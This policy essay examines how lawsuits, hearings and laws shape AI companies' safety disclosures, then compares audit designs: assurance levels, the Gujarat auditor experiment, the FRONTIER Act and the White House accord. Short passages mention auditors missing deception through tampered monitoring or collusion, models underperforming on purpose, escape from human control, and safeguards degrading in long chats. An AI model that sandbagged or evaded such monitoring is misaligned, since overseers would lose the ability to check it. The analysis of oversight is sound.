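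The case is weaker for the parental controls. OpenAI launched them 34 days after the lawsuit, which is very little time to build account linking, a detector and a human review process from nothing. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building them "earlier this year". Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT Parental Controls Will Be Available Soon*, described the controls as "seemingly in response" to recent cases, but also reported that the company was already working on safeguards. Both could be true if the lawsuit made OpenAI finish sooner. Readers can't check that, because OpenAI mentioned the earlier work only after it had been sued, and "earlier this year" could mean January or July.

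OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on the day of the Senate hearing but did not begin introducing the system until four months later. A company can reschedule a blog post by a week much more easily than it can reschedule a product launch. The hearing is therefore a good explanation for the timing of the announcement but a poor one for the timing of the launch.

Engadget notes that ChatGPT for Teens also dates back to the September 2025 plan. Events in the summer of 2026 therefore could not have started that work, though they could have affected the launch date. The school calendar could also have affected it, since mid-August is a sensible time to launch a product with homework tools.

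### How much a coincidence is worth

A launch soon after a lawsuit, hearing or new law is stronger evidence of a reaction if such events are rare. Suppose that they arrive at random, once every 120 days on average. If a company ignores them, a launch has a 6% chance of falling within a week after one by coincidence. If they arrive every ten days on average, that chance is 50%. Suppose also that a company reacting to an event would launch within a week 90% of the time. A launch within that week then multiplies the odds that the company was reacting by about 16 if events arrive every 120 days, but by less than 2 if they arrive every ten.

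Few families had sued over a chatbot when the Raine lawsuit was filed, and OpenAI responded the same day. By 2026, such lawsuits were common. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reported one on 11 June, ten days after Florida sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight state complaints and five private ones in one week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new lawsuits that week. With lawsuits this frequent, almost anything OpenAI launched that month would have followed one.

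Counting complaints can also exaggerate the number of separate events. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states coordinated their lawsuits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints containing long identical passages, so OpenAI may have experienced them as one large event.

### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, faced such lawsuits before OpenAI did. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, which announced new protections for minors within about a day. After two more families sued in December 2024, it announced further measures within the week. Because these lawsuits were rare at the time, the two fast responses are fairly good evidence that legal pressure affected when the company made its announcements.

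In October 2025, Character.AI went further than OpenAI has by announcing an end to open-ended chats for under-18s. Its stated reasons included recent news reports and questions from regulators, which is more direct evidence of the effect of pressure than any comparison of dates. California had also just acted on companion chatbots, in a group of AI bills that Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes. The company's statement suggests that pressure mattered, but not that any one lawsuit was responsible.

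A quick response may still protect few people. On Character.AI, parents could monitor a teenager's account only if the teenager invited them. According to the Oman Observer, the company's head of safety said in April 2025 that use of these controls was not widespread. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called parental controls "more like a Band-Aid".

Lawsuits against one company may also influence others. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine case could change the whole industry, as could the earlier cases against Character.AI. This makes OpenAI's timeline harder to interpret. Its work on parental controls began "earlier this year", after the first Character.AI lawsuits, and may have been a response to them.

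OpenAI might well have introduced age prediction without the Raines' lawsuit, though perhaps later. Google began estimating the ages of some YouTube users in the United States on 13 August 2025, two weeks before the Raines sued OpenAI, and legislators in several countries were already demanding age checks.

### Evidence that would be stronger

A dated internal plan would settle much of this. If OpenAI's staff had scheduled parental controls for December and moved the date to September after the lawsuit, the lawsuit gave parents the feature three months early. If the date had always been September, the lawsuit affected only the publicity. The Raines' lawyers could request such plans through discovery, along with messages explaining any change.

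A close match between a disclosure and the point in dispute can also be convincing evidence that pressure prompted the disclosure. OpenAI made only a small change when it added the waiting period for parental alerts to its help page, but the change concerned the exact point in dispute with the Youth AI Safety Institute, so coincidence is unlikely.

Researchers could also compare many companies before and after a legal deadline, including some the law doesn't cover. In an invented example, the share publishing a safety report rises from 40% to 90% among covered companies and from 40% to 60% among similar companies that aren't covered. The law's estimated effect is 30 percentage points, because 20 points of the 50-point rise would probably have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if both groups' shares would have changed by the same amount without the law.

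According to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none. If five of these nine companies were chosen at random to have frameworks, the chance of choosing exactly these five would be 1 in 126.

All five companies had published a framework by February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. The law could have made their frameworks longer or more precise, but it can't be the reason they exist. European law doesn't fully explain them either, since Mistral, the only European company in the index, has no framework.

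No published study seems to have properly compared what AI companies disclose under different levels of pressure. Accounting researchers have made similar comparisons for publicly traded companies, with conflicting results. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after American states made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when legal changes lowered their risk of being sued, which suggests that some companies disclose bad news to avoid lawsuits. Earnings forecasts are very different from safety claims, but these results are a reason not to assume that more legal risk always leads companies to disclose more.

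### How liability affects wording

OpenAI's descriptions of its parental alerts became more cautious over a year in which the number of lawsuits grew:

| Date | OpenAI's description of when parents get an alert |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | "when the system detects their teen is in a moment of acute distress" |
| 16 July 2026 | "in certain high-risk situations, such as indications of potential self-harm" |
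| 18 August 2026 | "in limited high-risk situations" |

The 2025 wording suggests that every detection leads to an alert. The later wording would still be true if OpenAI detected distress but sent no alert because it judged the situation not serious enough. A lawyer worried about deception claims would prefer the later versions, but so would an honest engineer who had learned how often the system failed, and the text alone can't show which of them was responsible. As a counterexample, Lauren Jonas made the much more specific statement in August 2026, with several lawsuits pending, that OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour.

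Parents who read "limited" at least learn not to rely on the alert, which they could not learn from the 2025 sentence. But a company that qualifies a claim so heavily that no test could contradict it avoids liability without telling parents how well the feature works.

The same incentive affects what companies promise. According to the law firm ZwillGen, companies covered by SB 53 may have to rewrite existing safety documents. Since the law penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, a company can reduce its risk by doing more to keep its promises or by promising less. Fear of liability may be one reason the leading companies retreated from their pledges to pause development, though some of them cited their competitors' behaviour, which is also plausible.

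### When candour is used against a company

In an unusually frank post published on the day of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first, then give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. This was useful for parents to know, because a quick trial of the chatbot would not reveal the problem.

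It was also useful to people suing OpenAI, whose lawyers could quote it as evidence that the product had a known defect and ask when the company had learned about the defect. Reassuring statements carry a similar risk. Tech Policy Press reports that the Raines' complaint quotes an interview from the day Adam died, in which Sam Altman pointed to OpenAI's "track record" on safety.

American courts protect companies from some of this risk. Under a common rule of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company had been negligent, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. But the rule generally doesn't cover a public statement admitting the fault, and California doesn't apply it to strict liability claims, which the Raines are also making. OpenAI's launch of parental controls could therefore help the family argue that ChatGPT had needed them.

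Disclosing a weakness can still benefit a company. If OpenAI had known about the weakness and said nothing, internal documents might have revealed it years later, and a jury would probably have judged the silence more harshly than the defect. But a company has less reason to disclose a weakness if it expects its documents to stay confidential, and a competitor that has never measured the problem has nothing to disclose. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put the more careful company at a disadvantage. Requiring every company to disclose reduces this disadvantage, because the more careful company is no longer the only one facing questions.

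### Documents that exist because of a legal duty

Before SB 53, a developer could decide for itself whether a model needed a system card. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as turning voluntary commitments into duties with penalties, and estimates that five to eight companies are large enough for its strictest requirements. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to check whether the law covers them. Coverage does not depend on whether a company considers its own models frontier.

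Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the redacted information for five years. Keeping this information could matter more than the published text, because it preserves evidence that a company might otherwise delete. If a model caused harm in 2028, the attorney general could compare what the developer told the public in 2026 with what it had redacted.

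A legal duty to disclose can still produce documents of little value. A company required to describe its tests can comply by describing weak ones, and companies that already published system cards may only have to add a few headings. The duty probably matters most for releases that a company would have preferred not to document.

Companies that sell shares to the public have a separate duty to tell investors about their main risks. A company can be held liable for leaving out an important risk but has little to lose by including an unlikely one, so risk disclosures tend to list many things that "may" happen. Investors learn more about what could go wrong than they would from advertising, but often can't tell which risks are likely.

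Anthropic's statements about the speed of its research show how the audience can affect the emphasis. In its August risk report, the company reassuringly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Almost three months later, it warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. A warning is to be expected there, since the law punishes companies for hiding risks from investors.

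Saying an event "may" happen can mislead if it already has. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July. METR was uncertain and Anthropic may have disagreed, so this alone doesn't make the filing misleading, but what Anthropic believed when it wrote "may" would matter in court.

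### David Robinson's resignation

Pressure from inside a company can also affect what it publishes. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it published about risk. This is one person's account of events that preceded most of the disclosures discussed here, so it may not describe how OpenAI works now.

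David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was also the main drafter of the second version of OpenAI's safety framework. These roles put him in a good position to compare what the company published with how it worked.

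Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay in The Atlantic. Robinson argued that OpenAI looks for problems after a launch and then improves its safeguards, and that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that staff were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider major changes.

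In the quoted passages, Robinson does not accuse OpenAI of publishing false results. His criticism is harder to test, because a system card can report every result correctly even if the company ran too few tests or left too little time to act on the results. He also called the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse". If they are, a precise score in a system card may give readers more confidence than the card's author had.

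Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought good intentions were not enough at the pace OpenAI was working. He concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company were a big part of the answer, though he thought new rules alone would not fix its culture. This is informed testimony that outside pressure is needed, but it doesn't show which kind works. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which may explain how widely his essay spread but has little bearing on its accuracy.

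OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was strengthening security and monitoring, and working more with outside evaluators. Constantin's report gives this reply some support: OpenAI had cancelled a model launch that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision followed a summer of public incidents, so it could show that OpenAI's process works, that outside pressure works, or both.

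### Favourable reviews and public relations

Concern for its reputation can influence a company without any threat of a lawsuit, but a company can improve its reputation through good publicity as well as good protection. In its July 2026 post on teenagers, OpenAI quoted the head of Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, calling parental alerts "a critical first step". OpenAI had consulted Moonshot while developing the features. Moonshot's advice may well have improved the alerts, but its praise is not an independent test of them.

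In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which had criticised ChatGPT's parental controls the year before. The institute could gain more influence over ChatGPT through OpenAI's membership, or it could become more reluctant to publish another bad result. Readers could find out by watching whether the institute tests ChatGPT again and what it publishes.

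Companies also choose which numbers to promote. In a post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that a new method had improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. If that is a relative improvement, the share of safe responses could have risen from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%, and a parent would view those results very differently. OpenAI gives its good results more prominence, though it also discloses some bad ones, as it did in the GPT-5.6 system card.

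Critics disagree about how much of this is public relations. Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that the way OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts felt "more like a response aimed at public relations" than careful thinking about what teenagers need. Torney thought the launch included important commitments but wanted evidence that they worked. On the largest risks, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute accused companies of "safety-washing", presenting their products as safer than rivals' when the differences are marginal.

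An announcement can be both good public relations and a real improvement. Common Sense Media's 2025 report of day-long delays may have led OpenAI to set its one-hour target for alerts, though the company may already have been working on faster alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that may also have been a response to pressure, or already planned. It lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had said it was considering the idea. If the company had said so only for publicity, it might never have built the feature, but saying so publicly also let outsiders check whether it followed through.

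## Who should pay, choose and license the auditors

Six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. PwC's favourable assessment of Facebook's privacy controls showed that hiring an outside auditor achieves little by itself. An audit's value also depends on how much the auditor can see, who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether anyone can bar auditors who do the job badly.

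### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell a quick audit from a deep one. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word. They proposed auditing whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor may examine a company's safest system and miss a riskier one. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product would have missed the contractors who used its models without biological safeguards. The company may also change a filter after the test.

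A hypothetical example makes the levels easier to compare. A company sells a well-protected chatbot, but some of its staff also use a stronger, unreleased model with no safeguards.

In an AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance"), the auditor examines one system, typically for a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch its safety filters on and off. The company supplies a little internal information, such as an organisation chart and written statements about training. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents meant to implement it. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and cannot detect deliberate concealment. In the example, the auditor would report accurately on the chatbot but might never learn that the internal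 model exists.

An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor also reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. The internal model might or might not come up in an interview.

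Sampling limits what an AAL-2 audit can find. Suppose a company ran 200 evaluations and misreported five. An auditor who reran 20 of them at random would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. The auditor would have to rerun about 90 to have a 95% chance.

At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. It continuously monitors how the company uses its computing hardware, so a large secret training run would show up as computing the company could not explain. This auditor should find the internal model, but it could still miss a sophisticated deception in which someone tampered with the monitoring or several parties colluded.

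At AAL-4 ("very high assurance"), auditors assume that the company may be cheating and has plenty of resources to do it. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, special hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what it has run, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. Brundage and colleagues compare this to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. The remaining gaps would be evasion methods that even the system's designers had not thought of, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

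Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They were unsure about the higher levels but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if large investments began soon.

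By one very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, even $5 million a year would add only 0.15% to its spending. It is therefore hard for the largest developers to object to audits because of the cost, though they have better reason to worry about exposing secrets.

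Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the proposal would also restrict auditors, as it calls for them to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

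### Where METR's reviews fall on the scale

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 well. METR examined one model, had close to the access listed for AAL-1, and relied partly on written answers and benchmark scores from OpenAI. For an AAL-2 audit, METR would also have had to rerun some of OpenAI's tests, interview staff in several departments and independently confirm that customers were getting the model it examined.

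METR's eleven-week study of research acceleration at Anthropic is harder to assign a level. Its interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but METR did not test the unreleased models, and even an AAL-1 auditor tests the model it is judging. On the scale, access to models and access to people increase together, but in this study they did not. A published level would therefore be more useful with a list of what the auditor saw.

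### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

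The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so an auditor did not lose money by displeasing a plant.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

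Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the true figure was 59%. They therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

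The experiment tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted central payment without back-checks, for example, could not assume it would get the same result.

### What carries over to AI

The auditors' incentive is similar in both industries. In an invented example, an AI auditor thinks a harsh report would bring a 30% chance of losing a client worth $3 million over the next year, an expected loss of $900,000. If a regulator caught it being lenient, it would lose a licence worth $20 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 4.5%. Central payment removes the risk of losing the client's money, and back-checks raise the chance of getting caught.

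Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. An emissions reading has a true value, and another team with the same instrument can measure it a few days later. Two competent, honest teams could study the same evidence about a model's chance of escaping human control and reach different answers. Paying auditors to agree with a second team might then teach them to guess that team's answer.

But many parts of an AI audit can be repeated, like a smokestack reading. A second team could rerun a benchmark, measure how many test messages trigger a parental alert, or check whether a safeguard is active on every way of accessing a model. A false report would also be easiest to prove in these parts. A regulator could start by rechecking them and treat judgements about overall risk separately.

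Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to measure smoke, while Brookings estimates that California's strictest AI rules cover only five to eight companies. Few organisations can evaluate those companies' models. If there were three qualified auditors and six companies, random assignment would still stop a company from choosing the friendliest auditor. But each company would have to share its secrets with more auditors over time, and each auditor would learn the secrets of several competitors.

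Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish plants after a bad report, which may explain why the worst polluters reduced their emissions most. An honest audit of an AI company would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

### The 2026 proposals compared

None of the main proposals under discussion in the United States and Europe copies the Gujarat rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two rows in the table because it would create two different outside checks. The rows on OpenAI and Anthropic rely on Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom has a stake in the comparison because it has spent two years developing and promoting one of the models it compares.

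| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses it | Standard | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | The developer, from a licensed list | Not stated | US Commerce Department | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The developer | The developer may, but never according to the result | Nobody | The developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report |
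| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Not in Fathom's comparison | No government licence | The government sets audit methods only | Not in Fathom's comparison |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled, but with safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator | Pooled funds | A licensing scheme | The government sets safety outcomes | Not in Fathom's comparison |
| Industry standards body | The body would test models itself | Not announced | No government oversight | Not announced | Not announced |
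| White House accord | Each company | Each company, by implication | Nobody | The company's own controls | A roadmap for controls, with no listed duty to publish the audit |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Not stated | Nobody, though evaluators must be qualified | The code's rules on assessing systemic risk | Summaries of safety documents, where needed |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the furthest along. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin in August 2026. The accord took effect in September 2026 as a set of promises. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September.

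OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June, according to Khan's (2026) close reading of the same name. Anthropic published its framework the following week. Both are non-binding policy proposals. OpenAI has since changed its position. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the company is backing the FRONTIER Act, which requires the licensing that Fathom found missing from OpenAI's blueprint.

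### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The bipartisan House bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill provides the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that the same sponsors released earlier.

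Only "very large" developers, meaning those that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would need an IVO. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only the yearly compliance audit. The compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, so settling it would not have shown whether the framework was good enough.

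The bill gives IVOs several powers that METR has lacked so far. Developers would have to provide unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft before the regulator saw it. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so in a supplementary report.

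Companies could still redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to justify doing so, and the government could read the full report. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought a redaction too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it within 30 days. Under its present arrangement with METR, by contrast, Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary.

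An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Fathom reports that Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block a release, while OpenAI's blueprint gave the government only an advisory role.

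The bill's standard may be its weakest part. An IVO has to judge whether safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation, its expected damage is $100 billion, so it passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $300 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, so an IVO that wanted to keep a client could easily choose the lower number.

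The definition also doesn't clearly require a company to add a cheap safeguard if the benefits already outweigh the risk. Regulations could fix this by setting more specific minimum requirements, which the bill tells the Commerce Department to write within 180 days.

Another problem is that the department could raise the coverage threshold of 10^26 computing operations but could not lower it. The bill directs officials to consider efficiency improvements when they review the threshold. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the sensible response would be to lower the threshold.

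Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. This argument is a good one for letting testing methods change, but less convincing as a reason to leave the acceptable level of risk so vague.

### The White House accord and the industry's own body

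The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises it more bluntly as saying that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

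The White House published the accord's first deadlines in December. By the end of that month, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

This order is awkward because the auditor could arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against, and might spend January helping to write them. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns against this kind of overlap, arguing that an evaluator deserves scrutiny when it judges controls it helped a company design. Desai also objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance,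 so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business. The objection is still strong, because two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a team for a year and the other bought a two-week review of a single control.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

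That last condition would make it quite unlike FINRA, a private body that collects fees from the firms it regulates. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules, and FINRA's members can't leave and keep selling shares to the public. A voluntary AI body could usefully share expertise and save companies from repeating each other's tests. But if it failed a founder's most important model, the founder might be able to ignore the result or withdraw.

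### Are there enough qualified people?

A law can require audits before anyone can do them well. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. Continuous coverage would take 60 full-time specialists if each of the accord's six signatories had a team the size of METR's for each kind of risk. That is probably too few, because each kind of risk involves many questions.

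Independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. The people who best understand how a leading AI company works have often worked at one, and a long cooling-off period would keep them out of audits while their knowledge is most current. Cybersecurity and accounting firms have more staff and long experience of checking internal controls, but this does not qualify them to judge whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Desai similarly argues that audits need both kinds of expertise.

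Under the EU code, a company does not need an outside evaluator if it fails to find a qualified one after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This exception is realistic, but it gives the company a reason to make the call unattractive to evaluators. The code also exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, so the comparison with the earlier model is very important.

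The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to retain an IVO starting one year after the government licenses the first one able to take a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first IVO then got its licence in late September, developers would have until September 2028 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. The delay would give new organisations time to form, but a single IVO able to take only one client would start that year for every very large developer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

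The shortage is a good reason to start with narrower audits, as long as a two-week review isn't given the same name as a year of work. It is also a good reason to let specialists combine their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology, and that software could do some of the repetitive checking. The bill also allows subcontracting, but the IVO remains responsible for the result.

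### Would paid verifiers go easy on their clients?

The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but lets developers choose among them, and it does not say who pays them. If developers pay, the arrangement would have the same main weakness as the old system in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that a competitive market would work because verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could encourage better testing methods, but verifiers would be competing for developers' business, and a developer might prefer quick approval to a better test.

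The bill has some protections against this. The government would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding. Officials could use that power to run something like Gujarat's back-checks, although the bill doesn't require them to choose cases at random or to check any particular number.

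The threat of losing its licence after a disaster is a weak deterrent to an IVO's leniency when such disasters are very rare. If an inadequate safeguard has a 1% chance of leading to an obvious disaster each year, a lenient IVO has about a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and would probably keep its licence over that time unless someone rechecked its work. Regular rechecks would therefore do more to deter leniency than waiting for a catastrophe.

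Pooled funding, which Anthropic supports, would deal with the incentive more directly. Each developer could pay a fee based on its size into a fund, and a public body could assign auditors and pay them from it. But if the companies controlled the fund's budget, they could still punish strict auditors, together instead of separately.

### Could a certificate protect companies more than the public?

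*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company whose model had caused harm could show a jury its favourable audit as evidence that it had been careful, even if the auditor had never examined the part that failed.

Under the FRONTIER Act's legal immunity, a licensed IVO would not have to pay for a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed unless victims could prove that its wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, had caused death or serious injury. The argument for immunity is that few organisations would accept a fee of a few million dollars if one mistake could make them liable for billions. But the threat of liability helps to keep auditors in other industries careful, so without it, licensing and back-checks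 would have to do more to keep IVOs careful.

Voluntary schemes risk protecting developers more directly. Fathom's model offers companies that opt in "legal clarity" and a label that customers can trust. If that clarity meant a defence against lawsuits, companies would want the easiest certificate that gave them that defence. Courts could instead treat an audit as evidence about the system the auditor saw, for as long as the conditions stated in the audit held. Careful companies would still benefit, but they would remain responsible for anything that had not been checked.

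The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws and one from Illinois as targets. One national standard would be simpler for companies and might be stricter than the state laws on auditing. But if federal officials licensed weak IVOs, no state could require better ones. The bill preserves general laws and laws protecting minors, so states could probably still sue OpenAI for deceiving parents.

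### Everyday harms

The bill's verifiers would examine only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines by the harm from a single incident, much as California's SB 53 does. The definition would therefore exclude a chatbot that contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers in 60 separate conversations. It would also exclude the failure of a parental alert.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that third-party assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. It points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even a rigorous audit can miss important harms if lawmakers define its subject badly.

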